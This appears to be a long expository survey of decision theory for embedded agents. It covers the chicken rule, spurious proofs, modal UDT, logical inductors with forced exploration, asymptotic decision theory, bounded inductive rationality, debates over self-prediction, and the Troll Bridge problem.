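The limits N and L are awkward because the right values depend on how long the genuine proofs are. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* removes them by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program ever stops. Slepnev credits the basic idea to Nesov and himself. The agent can find out whether a proof of any length exists by asking the oracle about a program that searches for the proof and stops if it finds one.

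Slepnev tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A second box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor has foreseen that the agent will take only that box, and is otherwise empty. In the world program, the prediction is another call to A(). A() = 1 means taking only the second box, and A() = 2 means taking both. From the code of U, PA proves that action 1 yields $1,000,000 and action 2 yields $1,000, and it proves no other payoffs. If PA proved that action 1 yields, say, $42, it would also prove A() ≠ 1, and the chicken rule would make the agent take action 1. The agent therefore compares the two real payoffs and takes only the second box.

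When the agent consults an oracle, PA cannot always prove each step of the agent's run, because the answer "no proof exists" may be true but unprovable in PA. The argument therefore has to assume that PA is sound, not just consistent. Slepnev originally wrote "inconsistent" at this point in his post and changed it to "unsound" after a reader corrected him.

Consistency alone is too weak, as a strange theory shows. Let T be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, T is consistent if PA is. But T proves that T itself is inconsistent, and therefore that every sentence has a proof in T. Now give the agent T in place of PA, and let the chicken rule check the ten before the five:

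1. T proves that the rule finds a proof of A() ≠ 10 and makes the agent take the ten. So T proves A() = 10, and hence A() ≠ 5.
2. Since T is consistent, it doesn't in fact prove A() ≠ 10. The oracle reports this, and the agent moves on to the five.
3. The oracle reports a proof of A() ≠ 5, and the agent takes the five.

If the theory is sound and proves that an action is optimal, the agent always returns that action. Slepnev values this because it gives "optimal" a meaning in a deterministic world, where only one action ever occurs. Although the agent's action is determined, the theory cannot prove in advance which action it will be.

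### Trying the best outcome first

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent that needs no separate chicken rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and returns the first one that PA proves leads to that outcome. If it finds no proof for any pair of outcome and action, it returns a default action. Like Slepnev's agent, it needs an oracle.

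The agent starts by looking for an action that it can prove yields 10. Suppose it tests the five first. Taking the five yields 5, so PA could prove that it yields 10 only if PA also proved A() ≠ 5. But on finding that proof, the agent would take the five, making A() ≠ 5 false. So if PA is sound, no such proof exists. The agent then tests the ten, finds a proof that taking it yields 10, and takes it.

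The method works because the agent makes the first half of the conditional true by acting on it. If the theory is sound, the outcome in the second half must then follow. The agents that went wrong relied on a conditional about the action they rejected, which was never tested because they never took that action.

The chicken rule is still implicit here. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then have to take that action or another that provably leads to the best outcome. Benson-Tilsen's safe lists, which begin with the highest payoff, work in the same way. But the implicit rule doesn't always prevent PA from proving what the agent will choose. If the agent tests the ten before the five, PA can prove that the first test succeeds. PA therefore proves A() = 10, which is harmless because the agent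 already has its answer.

### Fair problems

The best-first agent has a general guarantee, stated in provability logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes this as a modal logic for investigating what arithmetical theories can express about their own provability. Its formulas combine simple sentences using "and", "not" and □. One list of formulas describes which action the agent takes, and another which outcome the world produces. The agent's formulas may refer to the world only inside a □, so the agent's action can depend on what is provable about the world, but the agent cannot run the world to see what happens. In this setting, the best-first agent is called modal UDT.

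No agent can do well in a world that punishes it for its source code whatever it does. The guarantee therefore covers only fair problems, where the agent's action alone determines the outcome. Formally, a problem is fair if, for any two agents, the logic proves that they get the same outcome if they take the same action.

For every fair problem, there is a true axiom that can be added to PA so that modal UDT, searching for proofs in the stronger theory, gets the best outcome that any agent could get. The proof is short:

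1. Let the added axiom state which outcome each action leads to. Let b be the best of these outcomes, and let a be an action that leads to it.
2. Because the problem is fair, the stronger theory proves "if the agent takes a, the outcome is b". So the search stops at b or at something better.
3. If it stopped at something better, the agent would take the matching action and, because the theory is sound, would really get that outcome. But nothing better than b is attainable. So the agent gets b.

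An axiom that describes the payoffs nearly gives the agent the answer, but *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that a much less specific axiom is enough. For every variable-free sentence of provability logic, PA plus ¬□ⁿ⊥ proves or refutes the sentence if n is large enough, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front. These axioms are strengthened consistency claims and do not mention the decision problem. The same post adds that the guarantee should also hold for a modal agent that uses the chicken rule explicitly.

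For every fair problem, modal UDT succeeds if n is large enough, but no single n works for all of them. For example, a world could compute which of two actions modal UDT with plain PA would take in that same world, then pay 5 to any agent that takes this action and 10 to any agent that takes the other. This problem is fair because the payoff depends only on the action, but the agent with plain PA always gets 5. A stronger agent that adds ¬□□⊥, the claim that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, can prove what the weaker one does and take the other action. But someone could then build a similar world in which the stronger agent fails.

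The definition of fairness is also narrow, because it excludes worlds whose payoffs depend on what is provable about the agent. The Troll Bridge problem uses such a world, and the chicken rule fails there.

### What the remedies cost

An agent that follows the explicit chicken rule cannot prove what it will do before it does it. If it has an oracle and its theory is sound, it cannot even prove that it will avoid a particular action, however foolish. Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. He also doubts whether the rule is stable, since it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule.

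The protection covers only the agent's own action. Soares and Fallenstein apply the best-first method to a different program, one that always returns Low in a world where the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the method tests Med before High, it identifies Med as the program's best action. An agent using the method to choose its own action would take the action if it found such a proof, and this would contradict the proof. The method does not control what another program returns, so it cannot be used in general to determine what a program should have done.

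The agent's choice also depends on what its theory can prove. Slepnev's agent gives up if it finds no proof of a payoff for some action, and the best-first agent may fall back on its default. Soares and Fallenstein expect proofs to be missing in worlds with random events, where an action has no certain outcome. They also expect this when other agents are searching for proofs about the agent, because PA may then be too weak to prove what will happen.

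Without an oracle, someone has to choose the limits on proof length. Slepnev calls such a limit a "magic constant", since the agent cannot derive it from the world program alone. If L is too small, the agent misses the genuine proofs, and if N is much below 2L, it may accept a spurious one. The agent must also complete the search up to N before it acts on any proof about payoffs. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols, and doubling the length to 200 squares that number to about 10^340.

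Benson-Tilsen argues that replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't easily solve the problem. Where a proof-based agent may prove spurious conditionals about an action it provably won't take, a probabilistic agent has to condition on an event of probability 0, and the result is undefined. The closest analogue of the chicken rule is to take any action as soon as its probability is 0. Under the reflective probabilities that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2013, this rule may give those actions only an infinitesimal probability, which is above 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Benson-Tilsen suspects that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs must limit its self-knowledge in some such way, and he takes this as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty.

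## Choosing by learned logical probabilities

A logical inductor seems to avoid Benson-Tilsen's problem of conditioning on an event of probability 0, since it can leave some probability on every action while the agent is still choosing. Scott Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, studied an agent built on this idea. It faces a similar choice every day, and Aₙ and Uₙ stand for its action and its payoff on day n. For each action a, the agent uses the inductor's day-n prices to calculate

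Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a) = the sum, over the possible payoffs u, of u × Pₙ(Aₙ = a and Uₙ = u) / Pₙ(Aₙ = a),

and it takes the action with the highest result. In the five-and-ten problem, where Uₙ is simply the value of the bill it takes, this agent may take the five forever.

### A forecast that is never tested

The trouble comes from dividing by a small price. Suppose the price of "Aₙ = 10" is 50 cents, and the price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 10" is wrong by a tenth of a cent. The conditional probability of getting $10 is then wrong by 0.2 percentage points. If the price of "Aₙ = 10" is only a tenth of a cent, the same error can move the conditional probability from 100% to 0%. An inductor's errors shrink in the long run, but if the price of an action shrinks just as fast, the conditional probability can stay wrong.

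Garrabrant shows how this can happen with conditional bets, which are void if their condition fails. A trader can build one from ordinary shares. To bet at 90 cents that the ten-dollar bill yields nothing, the trader buys one share of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 0" and sells 0.9 of a share of "Aₙ = 10". If the agent takes the five, both sentences are false, so the share the trader bought is worthless and it owes nothing on what it sold.

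An inductor can start with one trader holding most of the wealth. Every day this trader spends everything on conditional bets that push the expected payoff of the five to $5 and of the ten to $0, so the agent takes the five. The trader's bets about the five are accurate and its bets about the ten are void, so it has the same wealth to spend the next day. Other traders may bet that the ten is worth $10, but their bets are void too, and they never gain the wealth to correct the price. Because no trader makes unlimited profits, the prices satisfy the logical induction criterion.

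A commenter on Garrabrant's post pointed out that this example is easy to repair. A short proof shows that the payoff equals the bill. If the inductor kept its probabilities consistent with the truth tables every day and gave probability 1 to whatever had been proved, it would give "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 0" probability 0. But the five-and-ten problem only illustrates the difficulty. An agent needs learned probabilities for problems where such proofs take too much computation, and the repair doesn't work for those.

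A reader also suggested adding traders who keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum. This wouldn't help, because the wealthy trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten.

### Forced exploration

Garrabrant therefore considers an agent that takes each action with some small probability ε, regardless of what it expects. This is the counterpart of the chicken rule for proof-based agents. To decide when to explore, the agent can use a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence today is below ε", whose truth no trader can reliably predict.

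With ε at 1%, the agent explores the ten about 100 times in 10,000 days. The wealthy trader loses its bets on each of those days and eventually runs out of money. Garrabrant concludes that the agent eventually takes the ten on about 99% of days. Taking the five on the other days costs it about 5 cents a day on average.

Other mistakes do more harm. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) gives the example of a button that destroys the world, which an agent with forced exploration would eventually press. If the agent has a one in a thousand chance of pressing it each round, it has a 63% chance of doing so within the first thousand rounds. Lowering the rate over time doesn't solve the problem. If the agent explores independently with probability 1/n in round n, it explores less and less often but never stops for good, so it still eventually presses the button. If the rate falls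 fast enough for exploration to stop, the agent may never correct some of its conditional expectations.

Demski would prefer an agent that experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. He hopes for a theorem showing either that such an agent learns well if it knows that no action is catastrophic, or that it explores everything except what it considers too risky. He had not proved either result when he wrote. An agent that starts out wrongly convinced that an action is dangerous would still never try it.

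### Why a random action may mislead

Exploration has another defect, which Garrabrant considers larger. The consequences of an action may depend on whether the agent took it because it expected the best result or because its exploration rule required it, especially if others try to predict the agent.

Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes, plus $100 times the inductor's own price for "Aₙ = 5". The amounts are illustrative, but Garrabrant's example has the same structure. The predictor here has no more information than the agent, so it can't predict when the agent will explore, and exploring doesn't change the price.

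| What the agent usually takes | Price of "Aₙ = 5" | Payoff from the five | Payoff from the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five | 99 cents | $104 | $109 |
| The ten | 1 cent | $6 | $11 |

In both rows, the ten pays $5 more than the five. The agent learns this from its random actions and settles on the ten, earning about $11 a day. An agent that usually took the five would earn about $104 a day. The data from exploration are accurate about random departures from a habit but don't show what would happen if the habit changed.

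The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If both start by cooperating, the agent's random defections do better than cooperating because the imitator does not foresee them, so the agent learns to defect and the imitator then learns to expect defection.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Garrabrant then proposed asymptotic decision theory, which has no forced exploration. The account in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) starts with a finite list of "embedders". An embedder is a model of the world with a slot for the agent. Whatever way of choosing one puts in the slot, the embedder returns a payoff, possibly with some randomness. The agent also has a finite list of simple strategies, such as "always take the five". Each day it does the following:

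1. It puts itself in the slot of each embedder and keeps those whose expected payoff is close to the expected payoff in the real world. This is the "reality filter", and the permitted gap shrinks over time.
2. For each embedder that passes, it estimates how much it could earn by choosing the best strategy for that embedder.
3. It picks the embedder with the highest estimate and acts on the best strategy for it.

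Suppose one embedder correctly gives the payoffs of the two bills, and another gives $5 for the five and nothing for the ten. As long as the agent takes the five, both match the payoffs it observes. But the first predicts $10 for the ten, so the agent tries it and receives $10, and the second embedder fails the filter. An embedder that wrongly predicted $20 for the ten would also lead the agent to take it, and would then fail. Unlike the wealthy trader, a pessimistic embedder can't avoid being tested, because the agent acts on the most optimistic embedder that still fits its observations.

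An embedder can also put a strategy in more than one place. In the example with the predictor, the right embedder replaces both the agent's action and the predictor's forecast with "always take the five", which gives $105, compared with $10 for "always take the ten". The 2018 write-up claims this advantage for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent, provided the agent learns to use the right embedder.

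Optimism works only if the list of embedders is finite. With infinitely many, one embedder could model a button as giving an electric shock on the first press and a reward on every later press, another could model it as giving two shocks first, and so on. However many shocks the agent receives, some embedder still fits the record and predicts a reward on the next press. The theory also treats each choice separately, so it doesn't cover planning a sequence of choices.

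The original paper claimed that choosing the best strategy for an embedder does at least as well as every strategy on the list. The write-up refutes this with a problem involving two boxes, a plain one and a shiny one that is itself worth $10. A predictor works out which box this agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. The agent learns that each box would have paid about $500 on average, alternates unpredictably between them, and earns about $5. A strategy of always taking the plain box earns about $500. Like the world in which modal UDT failed, this problem is fair but is built around one algorithm.

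The write-up conjectures a weaker guarantee that excludes such cases, but its author suspects that the conjecture is false because of the game of chicken played against a copy of the agent. One embedder substitutes a strategy for both drivers, and another substitutes it for only one. Both give the right payoff when the agent itself is substituted, so both pass the filter. The agent may then switch unpredictably between them and earn less than the payoff expected under either one.

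### Bounded inductive rationality

The theory of bounded inductive rationality also relies on optimism, but it doesn't require a model of the rewards that untaken actions would have brought. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that, in each round, picks one option from a finite set, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Options it doesn't pick have no reward, not even a hypothetical one. A hypothesis specifies a recommended option for each round and a promised reward for taking it.

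The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its average estimate does not exceed its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. There must be rounds in which the agent took the recommended option, and the running total of reward minus promise over those rounds must fall without limit along the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

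Let the reward be 0.5 for taking the five and 1 for taking the ten. An agent that always takes the five and estimates 0.5 fails the coverage condition, because the hypothesis "take the ten and get 1" predicts a higher reward in every round. The agent has to test this hypothesis, and every test yields the predicted reward of 1, so no evidence accumulates against it. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and must estimate 1 from some round on. To avoid overestimating, it must then earn 1 on average, so it must take the ten in nearly every round. The forecast that the ten yields nothing no longer matters, since the agent may reject an optimistic hypothesis only based on tests.

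Oesterheld and colleagues' main theorem is that such agents exist and can be nearly as fast as the hypotheses they consider. If a computer can list the hypotheses, and each needs time proportional to at most g(t) in round t, some algorithm satisfies the criterion in time g(t) × q(t), where q grows without limit but as slowly as one likes. The algorithm holds an auction in each round:

1. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less.
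2. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Every active hypothesis also receives a small allowance.

A hypothesis that overestimates its rewards loses wealth and has to bid less. Each hypothesis receives allowances that add up to infinity, so it can eventually afford another test, but the total handed out to all hypotheses per round tends to 0 on average. This limits overestimation, because total bids can exceed total rewards by at most the total allowances handed out.

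The extra factor q is unavoidable. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

The criterion also handles a problem that no logically omniscient agent can solve. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew which option it would take would prefer the other one. But the hypothesis "take the first option and get 0.5" is always accurate, so a boundedly rational inductive agent must earn at least 0.5 on average, which requires taking the first option in nearly every round. Similarly, if remote binary digits of pi are pseudorandom, the agent learns to prefer a payment of 0.6 to a bet that pays 1 when such a digit is 1.

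A more common standard for learning agents is regret, the difference between the reward an agent received and the reward the best option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can mean minimising reward. In one of their examples, an agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always gives p/4 more. An agent certain to take option 1 receives 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one certain to take option 2 receives 0.25 and has no regret.

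The theory concerns only the reward in the present round, so the agent doesn't plan. Its long-run guarantees can also take an enormous number of rounds to apply. Under one allowance that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n, so hypothesis 10 would need more than 10⁴³ rounds to save enough to bid 1. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also meets the requirements and shortens this to about 2,600 rounds, but it permits more overestimation along the way.

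The danger of exploration also remains. The agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a reward of 1 for pressing a disastrous button only if the hypothesis fails infinitely many tests, and the theory assumes that there is always another round. The criterion also doesn't settle the example with the $100 bonus. If the agent's rare tests of the five come on days when the predictor doesn't expect them, each earns about $6, and the agent may keep taking the ten. The agent does learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is right in every round, because one-boxing then guarantees the million.

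### May a deliberating agent have a probability for its own act?

An agent that uses a logical inductor divides by the probability of the act it is considering. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have such a probability. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes a weak thesis, that the agent gives none of its options probability 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the main defenders of the strong thesis.

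Spohn's 1977 argument assumes that a person's probabilities can be inferred from the bets they accept. Suppose option A is worth 4 less to someone than option B. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 has a net gain of 5, so it is worth taking the bet and then doing A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds, but its gain of 2 is too small to make up for the difference. Whether the person bets depends on the gain, not the odds, so no odds represent their probability for A.

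Levi's argument goes further:

1. Suppose A is better than B and the agent has a betting rate for A.
2. Taking a bet on A and then doing A is better than doing B, even if the bet costs as much as it pays.
3. So the agent should accept the bet at that price. Its probability for A is therefore 1, and its probability for B is 0.
4. An option that the agent is certain not to take is not available to it. So only the best options are available, and the principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out.

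Since Levi wants those principles to exclude some available options, he concludes that the agent should not assign the probabilities.

Rabinowicz finds a gap in each argument. Spohn's bettor must be certain of doing A after taking the bet, and this certainty conflicts with the weak thesis. In Levi's third step, the agent is willing to bet on A and do A together, but that doesn't mean the agent would accept the bet by itself. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow car may be willing to swerve and accelerate, yet unwilling to accelerate without being sure of swerving. Rabinowicz accepts that an offer to bet on one's own act can change how likely the act is. He concludes that betting rates are then a bad measure of probability, which seems a more natural lesson than that the probability doesn't exist.

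The betting arguments largely don't apply to a logical inductor. The traders make the bets, and their winnings are not part of the agent's payoff, so a bet on A doesn't itself give the agent a reason to do A. Traders can still influence the agent's choice by moving prices, as the wealthy trader did.

Spohn also argues that a probability for one's own act has no use, because a person simply chooses the act they like best. Levi agrees in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, and answers Rabinowicz that neither he nor Spohn calls such probabilities incoherent without further assumptions. Rabinowicz replies that a person can use them to decide which options deserve less thought. He adds that they can explain why some decisions are unstable, when leaning towards an act is evidence that another act would be better.

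Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, adds that the strong thesis would rule out probabilities for other matters too. A man who believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq couldn't have a probability for her worrying while he decides where to go. Hájek follows James Joyce, who argued in 2002 that a deliberating agent has better evidence about its act than any onlooker, because its own will is part of the evidence. Hájek's reply to Levi that is most relevant to logical uncertainty is that an agent may be certain it will choose rationally and still not know what it will choose, because it hasn't yet worked out which option is rational and wouldn't need to deliberate if it saw the answer at once.

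The thesis still has defenders. Liu and Price argue that it holds in a suitable sense because of how people know their own minds. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) takes a related view, using the example of a volunteer whose thoughts scientists control through a brain chip. The volunteer can predict a lunchtime walk because the scientists say it will happen, whereas a decision to walk would rest on reasons for walking. Predicting and deciding may well differ in this way, but that doesn't show that an agent can't do both. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers the weaker claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information and no randomness in the agent's decisions. For programs, this is clearly true if the agent hears the prediction first, since a program can do the opposite of whatever is predicted.

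Slepnev suggested that it might be a mistake to represent logical uncertainty by probabilities, because an agent's decision-making partly controls the logical facts it is uncertain about. A correct definition of the probabilities would then have to depend on how the agent is going to use them, and he had no alternative to propose. The five-and-ten problem gives his view some support. The inductor is nearly certain that the agent will take the five if the wealthy trader sets the prices, and nearly certain that it will take the ten if the conditional prices are better. The agent does as predicted in both cases, so both inductors are well calibrated about its action, but the agent with the better conditional prices earns twice as much.

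## The Troll Bridge problem

The chicken rule and forced exploration protect an agent from spurious proofs and from forecasts it never tests, respectively. Sam Eisenstat found a decision problem in which these safeguards cause a new failure, and Demski described it in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Not crossing is worse than crossing safely but better than an explosion.

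In the simplest version, the troll acts if the agent's logic, PA, is inconsistent. The world program U works as follows:

- If A() = cross and PA is inconsistent, U() returns −10.
- If A() = cross and PA is consistent, U() returns 10.
- If A() = stay, U() returns 0.

If PA is consistent, as most people think, the bridge is safe, and a program that always crossed would earn 10.

The agent is the best-first agent that took the ten-dollar bill. In this world it runs the following tests in order:

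- **Test 1.** If PA proves "if A() = cross, then U() = 10", cross.
- **Test 2.** If PA proves "if A() = stay, then U() = 10", stay.
- **Test 3.** If PA proves "if A() = cross, then U() = 0", cross.
- **Test 4.** If PA proves "if A() = stay, then U() = 0", stay.
- **Default.** Otherwise, stay.

### The proof that the bridge will blow up

Let B be the sentence "if A() = cross, then U() = −10". PA can carry out the following argument:

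1. Assume □B, that B has a proof.
2. Assume also that A() = cross.
3. The agent crosses only if test 1 or test 3 succeeds. So PA proves that crossing pays 10, or that crossing pays 0.
4. By the assumption in step 1, PA also proves that crossing pays −10. U cannot return two different payoffs, so PA proves A() ≠ cross.
5. PA therefore proves every conditional that begins "if A() = cross", including the one in test 1. It also proves that this proof exists, and hence that test 1 succeeds and A() = cross. Together with step 4, this makes PA inconsistent.
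6. By the code of U, the payoff is −10.
7. Drop the assumption that the agent crosses. What remains is "if A() = cross, then U() = −10", which is B.
8. Drop the assumption that B has a proof. What remains is □B → B.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

PA also proves that staying yields 0, directly from the code of U. If PA is consistent, tests 1 and 3 fail, because if either succeeded, it would lead to the contradiction in step 5. So the agent stays and gets 0.

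The order of the assumptions matters. *Troll Bridge* first assumes that the agent crosses, and applies Löb's theorem while that assumption still holds. A reader pointed out that this isn't valid in general, because PA may prove that C implies □φ → φ without proving that C implies φ. The order above repairs the argument by applying Löb's theorem to a sentence that PA proves without any assumptions.

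Eisenstat's original example has no bridge. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, action 2 pays 5, and the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it pays 10. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses Gödel's second theorem to show that PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". Let T be PA plus the claim that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0:

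1. T proves that PA is consistent, since otherwise the payoff would be 0.
2. T proves that the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 pays 10. PA can then also prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.
3. If PA is consistent and proves this, it does not refute the claim that T adds. So T proves that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T is inconsistent. So PA refutes the added claim.

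An agent that searches for proofs in the stronger theory PA plus ¬□⊥ can prove that crossing yields 10, and so it crosses, because the troll checks only PA for a contradiction. But if the troll instead checks whatever theory the agent uses, the same argument stops the stronger agent too.

### An agent that could weigh the risk

Demski objects that the proof-based agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure. He doesn't blame the agent for not crossing. It can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe, and it has no way to take a calculated risk.

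An agent with probabilities has less excuse. Suppose that P gives probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes, and that the agent follows these rules:

- If P(cross) = 0, cross. This is the chicken rule.
- If P(stay) = 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected payoff, and stay if the two are equal.

The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0. The argument is shorter than before:

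1. Assume □B, and assume that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of B. If P(cross) were above 0, it would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, and it would stay.
3. So P(cross) = 0, and the agent crossed because of the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
4. Dropping both assumptions gives □B → B, and by Löb's theorem PA proves B.

The agent is therefore certain of B and stays. It may still assign a small positive probability to crossing, but all of it comes from cases where the chicken rule makes it cross.

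The size of the loss from an explosion doesn't affect the agent's decision. If the loss were only 0.000001, the agent would prove by the same argument that crossing yields −0.000001, and it would stay because that is less than 0. An agent that weighed the risk would cross for a gain of 10 if it thought the bridge had more than about one chance in ten million of holding. Because this agent stays when the payoffs are equal, it would refuse to cross even if an explosion caused no loss.

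So far the agent has been logically omniscient, but Demski claims that the argument needs only an agent that respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A reader objected that an agent with a limited search might cross before it had seen the proof, and that the ordinary Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such a search. Demski answered that the bounded form of the theorem should apply instead, though it would need some further assumptions because a limited search won't always find the right proof. The result is therefore less secure for limited reasoners than for omniscient ones.

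### Crossing at random, and crossing for years

Demski counts exploration as another dumb reason to cross, because an agent that crosses at random hasn't judged crossing to be a good idea. Occasional random crossings therefore wouldn't let the agent see the bridge hold. He links exploration to the chicken rule through an intermediate rule, under which the agent takes any action whose probability is below some small ε.

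For an exploring agent, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose that PA proves B for some round and that the agent crosses in that round. The agent knew that crossing had a utility of −10 and staying had a utility of 0, so it didn't cross to maximize utility. Either it was exploring or P(cross) was 0, which would mean that PA is inconsistent. The bridge blows up in both cases, and Löb's theorem again gives B. If the agent explores in 1% of rounds and decides whether to cross in those rounds by tossing a coin, it crosses about five times in 1,000 rounds. Each crossing ends in an explosion, so the agent's experience now agrees with the proof.

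An agent that uses a logical inductor may do better at first. According to *Troll Bridge*, it can cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then stop on the day it finds the proof. Its record of safe crossings doesn't prevent this, because an inductor must bring the price of a proved sentence close to $1 regardless of what happened in similar cases. From then on the agent crosses only when it explores, so the prediction of an explosion comes true.

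*Troll Bridge* omits the proof for this version, but Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, had sketched one for a related agent. This agent chooses its policy for day n by the inductor's prices on a much earlier day f(n), such as log n. Staying pays 5, a safe crossing pays 10, and crossing while exploring pays 0. The sketch runs as follows:

1. Assume that a proof of "crossing on day n pays 0" exists by day f(n), and that the agent crosses on day n.
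2. If n is large enough, the prices on day f(n) respect this proof closely enough for staying to look best. So the agent must be exploring.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay 0.
4. By Löb's theorem, crossing on day n pays 0 for all large enough n.

A slower-growing f delays the refusal but doesn't prevent it. Demski said he had not checked the sketch in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it in the discussion below the post, particularly the use of "large enough" together with Löb's theorem. He suggested testing it on a trader who starts with 90% of the wealth and badly wants the agent to cross. Demski replied that this trader is ruined at once if prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof appears, but said he could see how the argument might fail if prices merely rise quickly. The inductor version is plausible, but neither post proves it.

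A learner that doesn't reason about proofs can also fail to cross. If the troll punishes exploration and the learner starts with a low opinion of crossing, every attempt confirms that opinion. But a learner that starts with a high opinion crosses and keeps earning 10. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* therefore excludes this case from the real problem, in which the agent refuses to cross no matter what it believed at the start. It also excludes a troll that punishes any agent that crosses without a history of successful crossings. No agent can build up such a history, so it can't be blamed for not crossing.

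### Whether the refusal is a mistake

A reader of *Troll Bridge* objected that the result depends on an arbitrary detail of the agent's code. The reader argued that the proof fails if the proof-based agent crosses by default, because crossing would then no longer show that PA had proved anything. Changing the default does not affect the result for the agent with the four tests above, because PA can prove that test 4 succeeds and therefore that the agent never reaches its default. The objection does apply to an agent without that test.

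Demski replies that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action. The troll can also change its rule to blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. Demski had not checked this variant in detail, but the argument seems to work as before. If PA proves B and the agent still crosses, either PA is inconsistent or the agent crossed by default, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases.

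Another reader thought refusing to cross was sane. If I cross, the reader argued, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea. I have then proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. So the bridge will blow up, and I should not cross.

Demski answers with the example of a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the player decides against the move. This reasoning is backwards, because the player should work out where the move leads before judging whether it is a poor one.

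When the reader pressed him on the example, Demski conceded that a player who already has reason to think a move is poor can sensibly expect more mistakes after it. He still objects to rejecting a move solely because of the expected mistakes. He was willing to call the proof-based agent's refusal sane, since that agent never takes a risk and can't prove that the bridge is safe. The probabilistic agent's only reason not to cross is the proof of B, which works only because the agent would act on it. The distinction is convincing, and it makes the probabilistic version the stronger case against the chicken rule.

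B can still be true. If the agent with the four tests crosses, PA is inconsistent, so anyone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. One reader concluded that B is the right conditional for an observer but not for the agent while it decides what to do. Demski agreed that this was the problem he meant.

### Controlling arithmetic by crossing a bridge

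In the first version, the payoff is −10 only if PA is inconsistent. So an agent that treats B as a prediction of what crossing would cause also treats crossing as something that could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski thinks this is arguably wrong. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* locates the error in the step from "the agent acts" to "its proof search succeeded". The search causes the action, so this step infers a cause from its effect. The inference is valid, but it doesn't describe what the action would cause. In a causal diagram, one finds the effect of setting a variable by first cutting the links from its causes. The post notes that logic doesn't yet have a good counterpart to this operation.

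A reader defended the agent by arguing that if its source code implies that it won't do something and it does it anyway, PA really is inconsistent, just as it would be if someone using PA saw a ball both stop and keep rolling. Demski doesn't find this absurd in itself, but objects that the agent is certain of the explosion only because it is, in some sense, certain of it, and that such thinking leads to poor results. With the modified troll, which also punishes crossing by default, an explosion no longer requires PA to be inconsistent. This removes the complaint about controlling arithmetic but not the one about circular reasoning.

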